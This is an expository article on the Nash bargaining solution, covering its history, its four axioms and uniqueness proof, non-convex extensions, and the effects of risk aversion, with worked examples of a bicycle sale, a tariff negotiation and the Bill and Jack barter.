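# The Nash bargaining solution: its axioms, the product of gains, and its use in economics and technology policy

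## The bargaining problem

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the benefit of an agreement between two parties who both want a deal but disagree about its terms. John Nash, a mathematician at Princeton, published it in 1950. The rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. A party's gain is what it gets from the agreement beyond what it would have without one. Economists use the rule to model wages, the prices that suppliers charge large customers, patent royalties and other terms that two sides settle by negotiation.

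A seller would accept 60 for a second-hand bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to 100. Any price between 60 and 100 makes both better off than no sale, and their gains always add up to 40. At 65 the buyer gains 35 and the seller 5, and at 95 the reverse. Both therefore have a reason to trade, but this does not determine the price. Nash's rule gives 80, which maximizes the product of the gains at 20 × 20 = 400 (at 70 it is only 30 × 10 = 300). Most people would name 80 without any theory, but the theory becomes useful when the parties differ in ways that make the middle hard to find, for instance when one fears losing the deal much more than the other.

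### Edgeworth's contract curve

Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly, and for a long time they thought its price was indeterminate. Edgeworth (1881) gave the classic argument in *Mathematical Psychics*. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, where the two must agree on how much Friday works and how much Crusoe pays. If they start from terms picked at random, there is usually some change that both would welcome, such as a little more work for a little more pay. They can keep making such changes until they reach an agreement where any change that benefits one man hurts the other. Edgeworth called the line formed by all such agreements the contract curve.

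Only part of the curve matters, because each man can refuse. At one end of that part, Friday does no better than he would by working alone, and at the other end, Crusoe does no better. Both men want to reach some point in between, but they have opposite preferences about which. Edgeworth wrote that the choice is "arbitrary in the absence of arbitration". In the bicycle sale, the corresponding stretch is the range of prices from 60 to 100.

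Competition narrows the range. Edgeworth added a second employer and a second worker, identical to the first pair, and considered terms that give the workers nearly all the benefit. One worker can then offer both employers a contract that all three prefer, which leaves the other worker with nobody to deal with. That worker has to make a better offer, and the workers as a group lose some of their advantage. At the opposite end of the curve, the employers lose some of theirs in the same way. As the numbers on both sides grow, the remaining stretch of curve shrinks towards a single point, the competitive market price, whereas with one person on each side it does not shrink at all.

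Edgeworth feared that this would allow deadlock and deceit. He quoted the economist Jevons on the art of bargaining, in which a buyer tries to discover the lowest price the seller would take while hiding the highest price he would pay himself. According to *Determinacy Restored*, on the history-of-economics HET Website, Edgeworth regarded haggling as outside economics and preferred to settle the matter on utilitarian grounds. Others attributed the price to the parties' "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, left it to the psychology of the bargainers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe Nash's work as the break with this tradition. In Nash's theory, the outcome depends on the parties' preferences, including their attitudes to risk, and on what happens if they fail to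 agree.

### Utility

To get a definite answer, Nash needed to know more than how each party ranks the possible deals. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), shows why with two people sharing a cake. Both prefer more cake to less, so their rankings have the same form, and only a difference in what they get without a deal could justify treating them differently. A theory based only on rankings can't account for one of them being willing to gamble for a bigger slice when the other is not.

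Nash took his measure of preference, utility, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who built it out of choices between lotteries. For the buyer of the bicycle, we can assign utility 0 to no sale and utility 1 to buying at 60. The buyer then compares buying at 80 for certain with a gamble that yields the bicycle at 60 with probability q and no sale otherwise. The utility of buying at 80 is the value of q at which the buyer finds the two equally good. For a buyer who cares only about the average amount of money saved, that value is one half. A more cautious buyer may want a 70 per cent chance before giving up the certain purchase, in which case buying at 80 has utility 0.7.

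The method works only if people's preferences are consistent. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed the conditions: a person can compare any two prospects; if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C; for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good; and replacing a prospect in a gamble with an equally good one doesn't change the gamble's value. Under these conditions, we can assign a number to every outcome so that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. From here on, "utility" means such a number.

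The choice of 0 and 1 was a convenience. Multiplying all of the buyer's utilities by five and adding three gives numbers that describe the same choices, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, insists that an outcome has a higher utility because the person prefers it, not the reverse. The numbers therefore cannot be used to compare people. A buyer with a utility of 0.7 is not necessarily happier than a seller with a utility of 0.5.

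### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Each agreement gives the parties a pair of utilities, which can be plotted with the buyer's on the horizontal axis and the seller's on the vertical. The feasible set contains every pair the parties can reach by agreement. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they make no agreement. An agreement requires both parties' consent, so either party can bring about disagreement alone.

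Suppose first that neither party to the bicycle sale minds risk, so that money gained can serve as utility. No sale is the point (0, 0). A sale at 60 is (40, 0), a sale at 100 is (0, 40), and the prices in between lie on the straight line joining them. The parties could also agree to toss a coin and trade at 80 only if it lands heads, which is worth 10 to each. This is wasteful, because a certain sale at 80 is worth 20 to each. Arrangements of this sort fill in the triangle between the line and the disagreement point. Economists call an agreement Pareto efficient when no other would make one party better off without making another worse off. Here the efficient agreements are exactly the points on the sloping line, and the dispute over price is about which of those points to choose.

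With the cautious buyer, the efficient edge bulges outwards. If the seller's utility is 0 for no sale and 1 for a price of 100, and the buyer's scale is the same as before, a sale at 80 is the point (0.7, 0.5), which lies outside the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An attitude to risk can therefore affect the bargaining problem even when the sale itself involves no risk.

Changing the units of a party's payoffs also changes the drawing of the feasible set, but it should not affect the outcome. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) has the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, and then doubles all of the Union's payoffs. This stretches the feasible set to twice its size in one direction but leaves the Union's preferences over tariffs unchanged. Nash's rule selects the same tariff, half of the maximum, in both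 versions.

Allowing every lottery also makes the set of possible utility pairs convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple must choose between the park and the cinema, which correspond to two separate points. If the couple can agree to toss a coin, each person's utility from the toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings, so the toss lies halfway along the line between the points. Lotteries with other odds give the other points on that line.

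Nash's own example shows how much lotteries can enlarge the feasible set. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money. Two people can divide nine indivisible objects in 512 ways, so the feasible set without lotteries is a collection of separate points. With lotteries, it becomes a solid polygon. Nash's rule selects a point that needs no lottery, in which Bill gives Jack everything but the box and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but their units are different and arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill got the better deal.

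Convexity guarantees that the product of gains has a single highest point. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its own edge, so that a highest point exists, and that at least one agreement would benefit both parties. Convexity is the most questionable of these conditions. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, points out that people may be unable or unwilling to randomise, and that some do not value lotteries at the average of their prizes. The feasible set may then still have gaps or dents. Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, redefined the solution so that it also covers people who do not value lotteries at this average.

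Working with utilities alone has another drawback. If a pay dispute and a quarrel over an inheritance produce the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, the theory treats them as the same problem, with the same answer. Who earned what, or who promised what to whom, can affect the result only through the two parties' utilities. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature, which the main rival rules share.

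### Nash's idealised bargainers

Nash explicitly idealized the two parties, assuming that they are highly rational, can accurately compare their own desires for different things, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes. He also began with the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, leaving threats for later.

Full information is the strongest of these assumptions, because it rules out what Jevons had called the art of bargaining. The buyer knows that the seller would take 60, the seller knows that the buyer would pay 100, and neither can bluff about it. They still have opposing interests over the price, a conflict that Edgeworth had found insoluble. Many real negotiations consist largely of the bluffing and guesswork that Nash assumed away, so we should not expect his theory to explain a strike or a lawsuit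 that arises because each side has misjudged the other's limit.

The phrase "equal skill" was awkward, because two fully rational and fully informed people cannot differ in skill. Binmore notes that Nash corrected himself in 1953. Binmore accepts that, under this idealisation, a game theorist's analysis of chess is the same whether the player is a chimpanzee or the world champion Alekhine.

### The Nash solution and Nash equilibrium

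The Nash bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one pair of utilities. It involves no strategies, unlike the better-known Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

A simple game shows how Nash equilibrium differs from the Nash bargaining solution. The buyer and seller of the bicycle each secretly write down how much of the surplus of 40 they demand. If the demands total 40 or less, each gets the amount demanded; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the buyer writes 10 and the seller 30. This is a Nash equilibrium, because either would lose everything by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. The same is true of every other division of the 40, including 20 and 20 or 37 and 3. Equilibrium alone therefore leaves the division as indeterminate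 as it was for Edgeworth, whereas the Nash solution is 20 and 20.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a paper Nash wrote for the RAND Corporation, describes two ways to reach his solution. The first is to list general properties that a solution ought to have and prove that only one rule has them all. The second is to model the negotiation itself as a game of moves and look for its equilibrium.

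### Prediction or recommendation

Nash defined a solution as the amount of satisfaction each person "should expect to get from the situation", which sounds like a prediction made by rational people. A few pages later he described the same point as representing "fair bargains", which sounds like a recommendation. Readers have taken him both ways. Kıbrıs judges a prediction by whether it matches what negotiators do, and a recommendation by whether it helps an arbitrator bring parties to a desirable agreement.

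Binmore rejects the second reading. He argues that ethical decisions require comparing one person's gains with another's, and that Nash's utilities do not allow such comparisons. Whether anyone likes the result is therefore as irrelevant as whether anyone likes 2 + 2 = 4.

Mariotti concedes that Nash's axioms make poor principles of fairness but still defends the solution as fair. His test is impartiality, which an agreement fails if another feasible agreement would give both parties more, either as it stands or with their gains swapped. An arbitrator who does not know how the parties' utilities compare will want a rule that passes whatever the true scales are, and Mariotti proves that Nash's is the only such rule among those unaffected by the choice of units. It passes because Nash's agreement has the largest possible product of gains, and swapping two gains leaves their product unchanged,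 so no feasible agreement can beat it in either way. This supports using the rule in arbitration, though it will persuade only those who think that gains can in principle be compared across people, even if no arbitrator can measure them.

Some objections apply to the Nash solution only as a recommendation or only as a prediction. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must award a single indivisible item to one of two claimants. The Nash solution requires a coin toss. But if the arbitrator's own preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the toss is worth the average of the two possible awards and cannot be better than both, so the arbitrator has no reason to insist on it. Anyone who recommends the rule has to answer this objection, perhaps by saying that an equal chance has value in itself. The objection doesn't affect someone who uses the rule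 to predict, because two claimants can agree to toss a coin without a third person whose preferences the toss must satisfy. Laboratory evidence, by contrast, counts only against the prediction. If students in an experiment persistently divide the money differently, the prediction is wrong, but an arbitrator may go on using the rule.

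## Nash's four axioms and the proof

Nash derived his rule in 1950 from a short list of required properties, or axioms.

Let S stand for the feasible set, d = (d₁, d₂) for the disagreement point, and f(S, d) for the pair of utilities that a rule f selects. The Nash solution is the point u = (u₁, u₂) of S at which the Nash product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

is largest, among the points that leave neither party worse off than at d. The restriction matters because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

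### Efficiency

The parties should not settle on an agreement if another one would make both of them better off. In symbols, if S contains points u and v with v₁ > u₁ and v₂ > u₂, then f(S, d) is not u. Nash's reason was that each party wants as much utility as possible from the final bargain. Two people who know each other's tastes would notice the better agreement and move to it.

This is slightly weaker than Pareto efficiency, since it allows an agreement that the parties could change to benefit one of them without hurting the other. The Nash solution is also Pareto efficient, because raising one party's gain while the other's stays the same always raises the product.

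One rule that breaks the axiom is permanent disagreement, f(S, d) = d for every problem. It leaves the bicycle unsold, although both parties would gain from a sale.

### Symmetry

Under the symmetry axiom, the parties should gain equally if the problem looks the same from both sides. A feasible set S is symmetric when, for every pair (a, b) in it, the swapped pair (b, a) is in it too. If S is symmetric and d₁ = d₂, the axiom requires that f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). For Nash this expressed equal bargaining skill. The theorem needs only symmetry, but Kıbrıs also describes a stronger version, anonymity, under which swapping the two parties' positions in any problem must swap their payoffs.

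A rule that cubes the buyer's gain before multiplying, and so maximizes (u₁ − d₁)³(u₂ − d₂), violates the symmetry axiom. Under this rule the bicycle sells for 70. The buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10, even though the triangle of possible gains is symmetric. Economists use weighted products like this to represent unequal bargaining power.

### Scale invariance

If we replace every pair (u₁, u₂), including the disagreement point, with (a₁u₁ + b₁, a₂u₂ + b₂), where a₁ and a₂ are any positive numbers and b₁ and b₂ are any numbers, the new pairs describe the same preferences. The rule's new solution must therefore be the old one transformed in the same way.

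The 1950 paper includes scale invariance in its set-up, not among its numbered conditions. Conditions 1 to 5 concern a single person's preferences, and conditions 6 to 8 are efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and symmetry. Nash sets each party's utility from not cooperating at zero, remarks that the unit is still arbitrary, and treats two graphs that differ only in their units as the same situation. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, stated scale invariance as a separate condition, and textbooks now do the same.

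The egalitarian solution, which gives the parties the largest equal gains available, violates this axiom. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, suppose the candidate's payoff is t, the tariff as a fraction of its maximum, and the Union's is 1 − t. Gains are equal at t = 1/2. If the Union's payoffs are doubled, equal gains require 2(1 − t) = t, so the tariff rises to 2/3. The Union does worse only because its utility is measured in a smaller unit.

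### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

If the parties would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other agreements become unavailable. In symbols, if T contains S and f(T, d) lies in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

Nash conceded that this condition was more complicated than the others and gave an informal argument to make it seem natural. If two rational people would settle on f(T, d) when all of T is available, they should also be willing to promise each other not to look for bargains outside S, since S contains the bargain they would make anyway. Once they have promised, S is their feasible set, so the solution for S must be the same point. In 1953 Nash described the idea geometrically as "localization", meaning that the solution's position depends only on the shape of the boundary near it, and not, for example, on how much the buyer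 could have got from the most one-sided deal.

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash did not name the axiom in his paper and had misgivings about it by 1953. Thomson prefers the term "contraction independence", which does not presume that the removed alternatives were irrelevant.

Suppose a new law forbids any price for the bicycle above 80. The Nash solution was 80 before the law and remains 80, because that price is still allowed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Without the cap, each could gain at most 40, so this solution is also 80. With the cap, the buyer can still gain up to 40 but the seller can gain at most 20, so each gets two thirds of its maximum. The buyer gains 26.67, the seller gains 13.33, and the price falls to 73.33. The main dispute about Nash's theory is whether the seller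 should lose from a law that only removed prices nobody was going to agree on.

### Why there is only one maximizer

A short calculation shows why convexity leaves the product with a single highest point. Measure utilities from the disagreement point, and suppose that two different agreements, x and y, both reached the largest product, P. One of them must give more to the first party and less to the second, or their products would differ. A coin toss between them is worth the average of the two to each party, and its product works out as

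P − (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂)/4.

The two brackets have opposite signs, so the toss has a larger product than P, which contradicts the assumption that P was largest. For example, gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, while the toss between them gives (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25. The lecture notes *Bargaining*, from Queen Mary University of London, make the same point with curves. All pairs of gains with a given product lie on a hyperbola that bends towards the disagreement point, so a straight line between two points on the curve passes above it.

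### The proof

The Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It is efficient because any agreement that raised both gains would also raise their product. In a symmetric problem, swapping the two gains at the maximizer would give another maximizer, and since there is only one, the gains must be equal. A change of units multiplies every product by the same number, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Removing other agreements does not change the products of those that remain, so the chosen agreement's product is still the largest.

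It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. The tariff negotiation is again a useful example, this time with a candidate country that dislikes risk, which Kıbrıs represents by making the country's payoff the square root of t. The Union's payoff is still 1 − t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The product (1 − t)√t is largest at t = 1/3, where the Union gets 2/3 and the candidate about 0.58.

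The first step of the proof is to choose convenient units. Subtracting each party's disagreement utility moves d to (0, 0). Dividing each party's utilities by its gain at the maximizer then moves the maximizer to (1, 1), so the largest product of gains is 1. In the example, this means multiplying the Union's payoffs by 1.5 and the candidate's by √3.

In these units, no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose that some point v did. By convexity, the whole straight line from (1, 1) to v is feasible. Moving a small fraction ε of the way along it gives a product of

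1 + ε(v₁ + v₂ − 2) + ε²(v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1).

The middle term is positive and, for small enough ε, outweighs the last one, so the product exceeds 1, which is impossible. This holds even if the product at v is small. If v were (0, 2.5), its product would be zero, but the point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to v is (0.9, 1.15), which has a product of 1.035. In the tariff example, the rescaled payoffs add up to about 1.97 at a tariff of 1/2 and 1.99 at 1/4, and they reach 2 only at 1/3.

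The feasible set therefore lies entirely on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and touches it at (1, 1). Because the set is bounded, it fits inside a large square T that has one side along this line and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If the parties could reach every point in T, the symmetry axiom would put the solution on the diagonal, and efficiency would make it the highest point of the diagonal within T, which is (1, 1).

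The real feasible set S is part of T and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the solution for S is also (1, 1). In the original units, (1, 1) corresponds to the point with the largest product of gains. By scale invariance, any rule that satisfies the four axioms must select that point.

Symmetry and efficiency determine the solution only when nothing distinguishes the parties. The other two axioms extend that solution to every other problem, because each can be treated as a symmetric problem with different units and some agreements removed. Someone who accepts an equal split between identical parties but rejects the Nash solution elsewhere must therefore reject at least one of these two axioms.

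### What happens without each axiom

Permanent disagreement, the weighted product, the egalitarian solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution each break one axiom and satisfy the other three, so none of the four axioms follows from the rest. (For the egalitarian solution, this assumes that a party can always throw away some of its gain.)

The axioms differ in how much they exclude. Dropping symmetry adds only the rules that maximize a weighted product of gains, as Kıbrıs notes. Dropping scale invariance allows many more, such as maximizing the sum of the two utilities and breaking ties in favor of the most equal division. Dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives also allows many rules, but they often give the same answer. Trockel points out that several well-known rules, including Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, coincide when the efficient agreements form a complete straight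 line from one party's best outcome to the other's. In that case, the other three axioms are enough to determine the answer. This covers the original bicycle sale and any division of a sum of money between two risk-neutral parties. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed axiom, therefore matters only when risk aversion bends the line or when something cuts it short, as the price cap does.

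### Roth's replacement for efficiency

Roth showed that the Nash solution is still the only possible rule if we keep Nash's other three axioms but replace efficiency with strict individual rationality. This condition requires that both parties end up better off than at the disagreement point, or f(S, d) > d. It applies to each party separately, whereas efficiency applies to the pair and excludes outcomes that the two would jointly reject. Neither condition implies the other. An agreement that gives one party everything can be efficient without being strictly individually rational, and a wasteful agreement may still benefit both.

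The proof shrinks the set of possible gains and derives a contradiction. Suppose that a rule gave the buyer and seller of the bicycle gains of 10 each, wasting half of the 40 available. Halving both parties' utilities shrinks the triangle of possible gains to half its width and height. The point (10, 10) is now on the edge of the smaller triangle, which lies inside the original one. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the solution for the smaller triangle must be (10, 10). By scale invariance, it must be half of the old solution, (5, 5). These results contradict each other, so no rule that obeys both axioms can choose (10, 10). The same argument rules out any wasteful agreement that benefits both parties, with each party's utilities shrunk by whatever factor brings a better agreement down to the chosen one.

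The argument fails at (0, 0) because half of zero is still zero, so the requirement must be strict, meaning that both parties gain. If we required only that neither party lose, permanent disagreement would also qualify as a solution. Roth notes that it is the only additional one.

The result is important for anyone who doubts that real negotiators find efficient agreements. If bargainers always gain something and obey both scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, their agreements are always efficient.

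*Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) discusses a result that Hervé Moulin published in 1983, which derives the Nash solution from just two axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and midpoint domination. Midpoint domination requires that each party do at least as well as if a coin toss decided which of them got their favorite agreement. In the original units, the line through the Nash solution in the proof above meets each axis at twice that party's Nash gain. In the triangle under that line, a coin toss over who gets everything gives each party an expected gain equal to their Nash gain, and no other point gives both parties at least as much. Midpoint domination therefore selects the Nash solution in the triangle, and independence of irrelevant alternatives carries it over to the smaller feasible set.

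### More than two parties

With n parties, the Nash solution maximizes the product of all n gains, and the proof barely changes. Rescaling the utilities moves the maximizer to (1, 1, ..., 1), and no feasible point then has utilities that add up to more than n. Roth's theorem also holds for any number of parties. Three risk-neutral partners who share 60 get 20 each.

Larger groups also allow comparisons between problems with different numbers of bargainers. Trockel notes that Terje Lensberg replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a consistency axiom in 1988. Under this axiom, if one of the three partners takes the agreed 20 and leaves, the other two, who now have 40 to share, should keep the same shares.

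All this assumes that nothing happens unless everyone agrees. If a second buyer in the bicycle sale is also willing to pay 100, the seller can trade with either buyer without the other's consent, so multiplying three gains as if each person had a veto would be wrong. A proper description has to list what every subgroup could achieve on its own. *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* lists John Harsanyi, Lloyd Shapley and Guillermo Owen among those who proposed solutions to this problem. Their solutions all reduce to Nash's when there are two parties, but none was originally derived from axioms. Robert Aumann supplied axioms for Shapley's solution in 1985, and Sergiu Hart did so for Harsanyi's.

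### Feasible sets that are not convex

Without convexity, the proof fails at the step that uses a straight line. Suppose the only possible gains are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.2, 4). The largest product is at (1, 1), yet the gains at (0.2, 4) add up to more than 2. This is possible only because the points on the line between them are not feasible.

The product may also have more than one maximizer. In an example from Peitler, each party's utility can be anything from 0 to 1, but the two cannot both exceed some limit, say one half. The product is then largest at both (1, ½) and (½, 1). If the parties can toss a coin to choose between these two agreements, the solution is (¾, ¾) instead.

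Symmetry and efficiency can contradict each other. When the only feasible points are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), symmetry requires equal utilities, so it selects (0, 0), which is worse for both parties than either alternative. The usual remedy, covered in Xu and Yoshihara's survey *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (2020), is to let the solution be a set of agreements rather than a single one. Symmetry then requires only that if (1, 0.9) is in the solution, (0.9, 1) is too.

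Independence of irrelevant alternatives also needs a new form. The standard one is a condition the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1959. If the feasible set shrinks and at least one of the chosen agreements survives, the new solution must consist of exactly the chosen agreements that survive. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity (small changes in the feasible set should not make the solution jump), this condition again leads to weighted products. The result depends on continuity. Peters and Vermeulen (2012), in *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions for non-convex bargaining problems*, studied finite sets of agreements without assuming continuity, and found rules that maximize one weighted product, then use another to choose among tied agreements, and so on.

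Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, argue that Arrow's condition is itself too strict. Suppose that a group can choose between an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, and that it keeps both because it cannot rank them. Then a third outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but still hard to compare with the unequal one. The group could sensibly drop the old equal outcome and keep the other two, but Arrow's condition requires it to keep the old equal outcome if it keeps the unequal one. Weakening the condition yields a family of less decisive rules, each of which selects everything that some weighted Nash solution would select and possibly more. The family ranges from the weighted Nash solutions themselves to a rule that excludes an agreement only when another would make everyone better off.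 That last rule leaves the choice among the remaining agreements open, much as Edgeworth did for Crusoe and Friday.

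## Why a product, and what it measures

The axioms single out the product of gains but give no reason why anyone should multiply one person's satisfaction by another's. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) treat the product "simply as a technical device" in *The Nash Solution*, a chapter of their game theory textbook. The product is easier to understand if we measure each party's gain in percentages.

### Equal percentage changes

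If the bicycle sells for 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. Raising the price by 1 would reduce the buyer's gain by about 3 per cent and increase the seller's by 10 per cent, so the product would rise from 300 to 319. At a price of 80, raising it by 1 would reduce the buyer's gain by 5 per cent and increase the seller's by 5 per cent, so the product would barely change. At the Nash solution, a small move reduces one party's gain by the same percentage as it increases the other's.

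To write this as an equation, let x be the money that the first party receives, u(x) that party's gain in utility, and v(x) the other party's gain. The product is largest where

u′(x)/u(x) = −v′(x)/v(x).

The left side is the proportional rate at which the first party's gain grows, and the right side is the proportional rate at which the other party's gain shrinks. Neither rate depends on the units used to measure the gains, so we can use the rule to weigh one party's gain against the other's without deciding whose satisfaction is greater.

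Logarithms express the same idea. Going from 10 to 11 raises the logarithm by as much as going from 100 to 110, because both are increases of 10 per cent. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximizing u × v is the same as maximizing log u + log v.

In Nash's drawing, the solution is the point where a hyperbola of equal product just touches the feasible set. If the gains there are u₁ and u₂, the hyperbola's slope is −u₂/u₁. If the efficient edge is smooth at that point, it has the same slope, so the rate at which the parties can trade utility equals the ratio of their gains.

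Trockel (2005), in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, interprets the product of gains as the area of a rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner at an agreement. The rectangle contains utility pairs that are worse for both parties than the agreement. The Nash solution maximizes this area, so it is better for both parties than the largest area of alternatives. Trockel compares this to the Borda count, a voting method that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them. The comparison is loose because most of the rectangle consists of wasteful arrangements that nobody would propose.

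### Why no other formula will do

Many formulas favor balanced gains. We could, for example, add the square roots of the gains instead of their logarithms. That sum ranks gains of (1, 4) above (2, 2), because 1 + 2 is more than 1.41 + 1.41. But if we measure the first party's utility in units a quarter of the size, the same two agreements become (4, 4) and (8, 2), and the second ranks higher.

Suppose we want to rank agreements so that units don't matter, the parties are treated alike and more for both is better. Treating the parties alike makes gains of (1, 2) as good as (2, 1). Doubling the first party's numbers only changes the units, so (2, 2) is as good as (4, 1). With other numbers, the same two steps show that multiplying one gain by any amount and dividing the other by the same amount gives an equally good pair. All pairs with the same product are therefore equally good, and a larger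 product is better.

Nakada and Nakamura give a general argument that also covers rankings that favor one party. They replace each gain with its logarithm, so that a change of units adds a constant to each party's numbers. The ranking must stay the same when these constants are added. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a continuous ranking with this property must compare weighted sums of the logarithms, with fixed weights. If the ranking treats the parties alike, the weights are equal.

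The argument requires a single ranking of all agreements. An arbitrator may well have one, but a buyer and a seller want opposite things and need not act as if they shared one, unless we accept independence of irrelevant alternatives or its set-valued version.

The product also changes little near its maximum. One of Nakada and Nakamura's less decisive rules counts an agreement as better than another only if everyone gains more or the product is larger by some minimum proportion. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the rule allows any price for the bicycle from about 78 to 82. An arbitrator who is slightly unsure of the parties' utilities has little reason to insist on exactly 80.

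### Bill and Jack's barter

In Nash's barter example, Bill trades objects he values at 8 for objects he values at 20, so he gains 12. Jack trades objects he values at 4 for objects he values at 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60.

If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. If he gave away the box as well, they would be 8 and 6, with a product of 48. The percentages cannot balance exactly because the objects cannot be divided. But keeping the ball would increase Bill's gain by 17 per cent and reduce Jack's by 20 per cent, while giving away the box would reduce Bill's by 33 per cent and increase Jack's by only 20 per cent. The same comparison works for all nine objects.

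| Object | Utility to Bill | Share of Bill's gain of 12 | Utility to Jack | Share of Jack's gain of 5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2 | 17% | 4 | 80% | Jack |
| Whip | 2 | 17% | 2 | 40% | Jack |
| Ball | 2 | 17% | 1 | 20% | Jack |
| Bat | 2 | 17% | 2 | 40% | Jack |
| Box | 4 | 33% | 1 | 20% | Bill |
| Pen | 10 | 83% | 1 | 20% | Bill |
| Toy | 4 | 33% | 1 | 20% | Bill |
| Knife | 6 | 50% | 2 | 40% | Bill |
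| Hat | 2 | 17% | 2 | 40% | Jack |

No other division has a larger product, because each object ends up with the person for whom it is the larger percentage of their gain. If we divide Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5, each gains 1. Each object is then with the person who values it more in these units, so no other division can make the two gains add up to more than 2. Two gains that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, which this division reaches.

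Trockel connects this with a result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1969. Usually, no agreement both maximizes total utility and shares it equally. Shapley showed that an agreement can do both if we choose the units suitably, and that with two parties this agreement is the Nash solution. Here, 12 of Bill's units would count for as much as 5 of Jack's. Trockel compares such exchange rates to prices in a competitive market. But the rates are derived from the solution, so they are not independent evidence that Bill's 12 units and Jack's 5 are equally valuable.

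### Dividing money

Suppose that Bill and Jack also have cash, and that the numbers in the table are dollars. Each object can now go to whoever values it more. Bill gives Jack only the book and receives the pen, the toy and the knife, which creates a surplus of $18, all of which goes to Bill. He then pays Jack $9, so each gains $9. In the barter, Jack received the ball although Bill valued it more, because Bill had no other way to compensate him.

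The Nash solution splits the surplus equally when the parties can transfer money and each party's utility is linear in it, meaning every extra dollar is worth the same to that party. If the surplus is M and one party receives x of it, the product x(M − x) is largest at x = M/2. Each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the surplus. Nash presented linear utility as an approximation that holds when the sums are small enough.

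### Risk aversion

The approximation fails when a party values each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose two parties divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. The first party's utility from x dollars is √x, and the second's is linear. At an equal split, one more dollar would raise the first party's utility by 1 per cent but the second's by 2 per cent, so the equal split isn't the Nash solution. As in the tariff negotiation with the cautious candidate country, the party with square-root utility gets only a third, or 33.33 dollars in this case.

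Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, replacing one bargainer with a more risk-averse one helps the opponent. One person is more risk-averse than another if their utility function is a concave (downward-bending) transformation of the other's. With utility set to zero at disagreement, such a transformation reduces the percentage that an extra dollar adds to utility. At the old agreement, gaining a dollar would then raise the opponent's utility by a larger percentage than losing a dollar would lower the more risk-averse person's. The same theorem holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

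Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the theorem depends on attitudes to the worst outcomes. Suppose a bargainer values each of the first 40 dollars equally, while the value of each further dollar starts at 0.6 of that and is inversely proportional to the total received. This bargainer is more cautious than the square-root bargainer about every gamble among amounts above 40, but less cautious about ending up with little or nothing. As a result, they get 40 from the linear opponent, while the square-root bargainer gets 33.33. Rausser and Simon prove that a bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about all gambles except those that include breakdown or comparably bad outcomes, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. An investor's caution about ordinary market risks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they would do in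 a negotiation.

The theorem also assumes that agreements are riskless. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that the effect can reverse when an agreement might leave a party worse off than disagreement. Suppose a contractor does a job worth 100 to a client. Apart from the fee, the job gives the contractor an even chance of gaining or losing 80. If both are risk-neutral, the fee is 50. If the contractor's losses count double, the fee rises to 63.33, because the client must compensate the contractor for the risk.

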